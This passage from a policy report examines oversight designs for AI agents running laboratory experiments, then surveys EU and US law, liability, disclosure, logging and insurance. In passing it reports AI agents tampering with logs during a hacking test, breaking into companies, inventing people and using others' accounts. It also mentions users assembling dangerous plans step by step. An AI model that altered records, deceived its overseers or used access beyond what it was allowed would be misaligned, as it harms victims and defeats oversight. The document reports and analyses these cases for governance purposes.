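Scientist AI is meant to limit this problem by estimating whether statements are true instead of searching for the most effective plan. It could also withhold an answer if the guardrail predicts that releasing it would cause harm. Fornasiere and colleagues propose stopping public users from asking what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do in their place. But a user could ask about many steps one at a time and assemble a plan from the answers. These measures would make it harder to get dangerous advice, but access would still need restrictions.

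### A search for a battery material

Suppose a company wants a solid electrolyte that conducts well and does not burn. An electrolyte is the material that carries charge between a battery's electrodes. One general agent could do everything after people set the goal. The table shows one way to apply each proposal instead.

| Step | Semi-autonomous agent | Bounded services | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
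| Set the goal and safety limits | People | People | People |
| Suggest materials | Agent | Chemistry program | Explainer suggests, predictor scores |
| Choose the next batch | Agent, within an approved range | Planning program, then a person approves | People, from a ranked list |
| Order ingredients | Agent asks, a person approves | Purchasing program with a fixed list | People |
| Make and test samples | Agent, using code that people wrote | Robot program | People, or a robot program they start |
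| Interpret the results | Agent | Analysis program | Predictor, with the new results in its input |

The slowdown depends on how long people take to decide. The figures below are estimates that assume making and testing each batch takes 72 hours.

| Arrangement | Time for decisions | Whole round | Rounds in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general agent | 1 hour | 73 hours | 59 |
| Semi-autonomous agent | 8 hours | 80 hours | 54 |
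| Bounded services | 12 hours | 84 hours | 52 |
| Scientist AI | 24 hours | 96 hours | 45 |

On these assumptions, the slowest arrangement completes about a quarter fewer rounds than the general agent. Gwern's point about speed would matter much more if the laboratory work took only six hours, because a round with Scientist AI would then take more than four times as long as one with the agent. It would hardly matter in long-term tests, such as charging and discharging a battery 500 times. At two hours a cycle, that takes about six weeks, and an extra day for a decision adds only 2%.

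In return, the company gets more chances to stop a dangerous experiment. Some promising solid electrolytes contain sulfides, which can release toxic hydrogen sulfide in moist air. A general agent that overlooked this could order the ingredients and start making the material in an ordinary room. Under the semi-autonomous arrangement, a person would have to approve the new ingredient first. With bounded services, the purchasing program would reject any item not on its list, and the robot program could block work with sulfides unless a sensor showed that the air was dry. Scientist AI could estimate the chance of a gas release before anyone placed the order, though the estimate could be wrong. Nobody has measured how many accidents any of these arrangements would prevent.

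A company could combine them now, with a person approving new materials and separate programs enforcing the limits, and add Scientist AI as a further check if LawZero's system works. But a company that relied on Scientist AI's ranked list might try to recover its 14 lost rounds by having software automatically order and run the top-ranked batch. It would then have built an agent, and a person would no longer see the sulfide on the list before the order went out.

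## Law and liability

If a company's AI software ordered a sulfide and a robot mixed it, three bodies of law would cover parts of the system. AI laws mostly regulate the model's developer, laboratory rules depend on the material, and product-safety law covers the robot. Almost none of these laws addresses the decision to combine the parts. Workplace safety law comes closest, because it requires employers to protect their staff from hazards of every kind, but it does not protect the public from what a laboratory makes.

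### Software and frontier models

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Use inside the developer's own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 | Documentation of general-purpose models; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable | Largely outside the model rules if purely internal |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Framework must cover it; risk summaries go to the state every three months |
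| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Framework must cover it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Risk summaries go to the state every three months |

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and general-purpose models, such as large language models, according to their capability. Its main rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI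 Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay postponed this problem without solving it.

The delay did not affect the duties of model developers, which started in August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. But these duties mostly depend on a developer placing its model on the EU market. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Most of the rules may therefore not apply to an unreleased model that runs experiments inside an AI company.

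Laboratory research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research. A general agent that also handles a company's email would not qualify for the exemption, but that would not make it high-risk. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" as an example in a list of codes for the expertise of outside assessors, but the code creates no duties for agents.

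California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), goes further on internal use. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. The public has no right to see the quarterly summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law.

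SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophe. A single incident must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also have to report only a few kinds of incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have qualified. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that tried to tamper with logs come closest to this description, but they were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether it was designed to provoke deception.

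New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists internal use among the subjects a framework must cover. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version exempts academic research and applies only to models developed or operated in New York.

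Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers must run an anonymous reporting process and give monthly updates to employees who use it. Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury require a report within 24 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The audit improves on self-reporting, but it examines whether a developer meets its legal obligations, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

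Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. For agents in laboratories, the larger gap is that all three state laws regulate developers, so a drug company that gives another firm's model control of its robots has no duties under them.

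### Laboratories

The United States has no single law on biological safety. The Federal Select Agent Program carries legal penalties but covers only certain organisms and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Other laws, government guidance and self-regulation cover the rest.

Two policies from 2026 are relevant to AI-designed experiments. In July the White House issued a policy against high-risk life-science research. It applies to plans to create or modify an organism in ways it defines as dangerous, even if a computer produced the design. Purely computational research remains permitted unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. In November a second policy required everyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified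 suppliers that screen customers and sequences. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

A private cloud laboratory without federal funding could therefore still use an uncertified supplier. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would require suppliers to carry out screening. Congress had not made screening mandatory by mid-November, and any bill it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

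The Congressional Research Service describes cloud laboratories but reports no federal duty specific to them. The July policy applies to experiments based on what they would produce, whether a person or an AI chose them. This is a sensible way to cover known dangers, and it will not go out of date when AI models change. But the policy does not require anyone to approve an AI's choice of experiment, and it does not cover ordinary chemistry.

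An older workplace rule may be useful for overseeing AI agents that run chemical reactions. The laboratory standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan that states which operations need the employer's approval before they begin. The standard does not mention AI, but a laboratory could use its plan to require approval for any reaction that an agent has not run before.

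### Machines

On 20 January 2027 the EU Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not let the machine go beyond its defined task and movement space.
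- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

A machine must not change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. This would rule out an agent that shortens a robot's stopping distance to speed up its work.

The limit on tasks is harder to apply to a general-purpose robot. If the manufacturer defines the task as "assist in a laboratory", the definition covers almost any action. A narrower definition, such as "move sealed plates between two machines", restricts what the robot may do, but the buyer loses most of its generality. Manufacturers will have an incentive to choose the broad definition.

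It is also unclear which machines count as self-evolving. Most AI systems stop learning before release. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial site and so a weak authority, argues that the answer under the Regulation depends on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. A regulator that looked only for changes in the model would miss an agent that alters its behaviour through its saved notes.

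According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions must undergo outside assessment. This rule would not require assessment of a robot whose model plans the work while a conventional sensor and controller stop the arm. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep the model out of safety functions, which is also the better engineering choice. However, this leaves the model's judgement unexamined in cases where a robot moves safely but does the wrong thing.

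The Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under the Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. For the 18 months before then, robots may reach the market under the Regulation's existing, less extensive rules on AI.

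The Regulation exempts machines, including robots, that are specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A custom rig for one project might qualify, but a standard robot arm in a permanent autonomous laboratory would not. Workplace safety law still applies to both.

Robot standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary, but they can have legal effect. EU law presumes that a machine that follows a formally recognised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In the US, OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machinery.

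### One injury, four possible defendants

Suppose a laboratory buys a robot arm in 2027 and connects it to an agent built on a commercial model. A researcher asks the agent to improve a reaction. The agent misreads the label on a bottle through the robot's camera, mistaking 30% hydrogen peroxide for 3%, and orders the robot to add it. The mixture boils over, and the arm spills it on a technician's hands. The arm was moving slowly enough for its safety functions to allow it near people.

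The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. An injured person must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a company fails to comply. They must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that the defect or link is likely.

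American negligence law varies by state, but the technician would generally have to show that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Many states also make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, though courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

| Possible defendant | EU Product Liability Directive | US negligence law |
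|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable if the model was defective and caused the injury | Liable if it tested or warned carelessly and the injury was foreseeable |
| Laboratory operator | May count as a manufacturer because it assembled the system for its own use; national rules may protect it as an employer | Usually protected, because workers' compensation pays the technician instead |
| Robot maker | Liable if the arm was defective; has a good defence if it worked as specified | Liable for careless design or inadequate warnings |
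| Researcher who set the task | Not liable as a user; national fault rules may apply | Usually protected as a fellow employee; an outside customer would not be |

The laboratory made the most obvious mistake by letting an agent act on a single reading of a label when a barcode could have confirmed the contents, but in the United States it would be the hardest of the companies to sue. The technician would probably sue the model developer instead, which would reply that it sold a general model, warned that the model makes mistakes and never approved it for handling chemicals. That defence is reasonable if the warnings were specific, but weaker if the developer advertised the model for laboratory work, especially since tests such as LABSHIELD had already shown that models often miss hazards in laboratory scenes.

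The robot maker has the best defence because its arm followed a valid command and no safety function could detect the liquid's concentration. The laboratory may also have taken over some of the maker's responsibility. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unforeseen change that creates a hazard and requires new protective measures can count as a substantial modification, and whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part.

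The two systems can also lead to different payments. Suppose the technician's losses are 400,000 in local currency, and a court attributes 50% of the fault to the laboratory, 30% to the model developer and 20% to the robot maker. Under the Directive, the technician could recover all 400,000 from any one liable manufacturer, which could then seek contributions from the others. In an American state that limits each defendant to its own share and counts the employer's fault, the developer would pay 120,000 and the robot maker 80,000. The technician would have to rely on workers' compensation for the rest, and it usually pays nothing for pain and suffering.

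If the robot reached the market before 9 December 2026 and the model came later, different directives could govern two parts of the same accident. Only individuals can claim compensation under the new Directive, so a company whose database an agent damaged would have to rely on contract or national fault law. The companies that agents broke into in 2026 may not have had a contract with the developer responsible.

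### What developers disclose

Developers and operators hold most of the evidence that any of these claims would depend on. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, found that developers of 25 of its 30 agents published no results from internal safety tests, and that 23 agents had no public information on testing by outsiders. Developers published safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the model, for four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy.

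The first index covered 67 agents. According to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), under a fifth of their developers had published a formal safety policy, and under a tenth had reported any testing by outsiders. In the later index, the figure for outside testing was seven in 30, but this is weak evidence of progress because that index concentrated on prominent products, whose developers can more easily afford testing. Developers may also have run tests they didn't disclose, but without disclosure a laboratory can't tell whether anyone tested an agent for the work the laboratory plans to give it.

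After an accident, private records matter more than published ones. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, notes that in the 2026 break-ins the companies responsible held the main evidence and reviewed it only when prompted by something else. Some victims of Anthropic's models learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether they could use their own logs to tell an agent from routine automated traffic, and whether their contracts require suppliers to report incidents.

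### Identification, logging, licensing and insurance

| Proposal | What it would add in the peroxide case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identification | Shows which agent gave the order and for whom | A malicious user can avoid or steal an identity |
| Logging | Shows what the camera saw and what the model concluded | Records are useless if nobody reviews them or if the agent can alter them |
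| Licensing | Lets an authority check the laboratory before it starts | Slow, and costly for small laboratories |
| Compulsory insurance | Ensures that money is available for the technician | Insurers have little data for setting prices |

An identification system would give each agent a credential linked to a responsible person or organisation. AI Frontiers describes proposals that would also let institutions trace actions to particular agents and reverse some of them. Identification would help a cloud laboratory find out who is responsible for an order, but it would have helped less in the 2026 incidents, in which agents invented people and used other people's accounts.

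Logging is the most useful of the four for liability and the cheapest to start. A good log would store the camera image, the model's reading of the label, the command to the robot and any human approval, all where the agent cannot edit them. The Machinery Regulation already requires some records, but only for software that performs safety functions. In the peroxide case, the required records might show that the arm kept to its speed limit but contain nothing about the label.

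Licensing could apply to equipment, operators or auditors. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase and tracking of later transfers. Equipment licences would address the risk that malicious people assemble their own automated laboratories, which screening by cloud laboratories cannot prevent. The report also proposes that licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards in frontier models, and that all synthetic DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) be screened. It warns that excessive regulation could slow medical research.

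Compulsory insurance would make it less important which defendant can pay. Insurers might also require barcodes or tested emergency stops. But premiums would be hard to set from a short accident record. If an insurer covered 200 similar laboratories for a year without a serious accident, the 3/n rule would exclude only accident rates above about 1.5% a year. If a serious accident costs €2 million, the fair annual premium per laboratory could be anywhere from almost nothing to €30,000. A cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range, and a catastrophe could still exceed what it can pay.

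Critics object that rules written for today's agents will soon be out of date. The computing threshold in the state laws is an example, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Rules based on the hazard should last longer. A requirement for independent confirmation before any automated system uses a concentrated oxidiser would apply to language models and to whatever replaces them.

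The other objection is that small laboratories will bear the heaviest burden. A yearly inspection that costs €20,000 would take 10% of a €200,000 budget but only 0.1% of a €20 million one. The state laws avoid this by exempting small developers from their main duties, and the EU has extended some of its concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones. Exemptions based on size are reasonable for paperwork, but size is a poor guide to physical danger, since a three-person laboratory can own a toxic gas cylinder. A fairer arrangement would require little of any laboratory whose agent only measures harmless samples, and would subsidise inspections for small laboratories that let agents handle dangerous materials.
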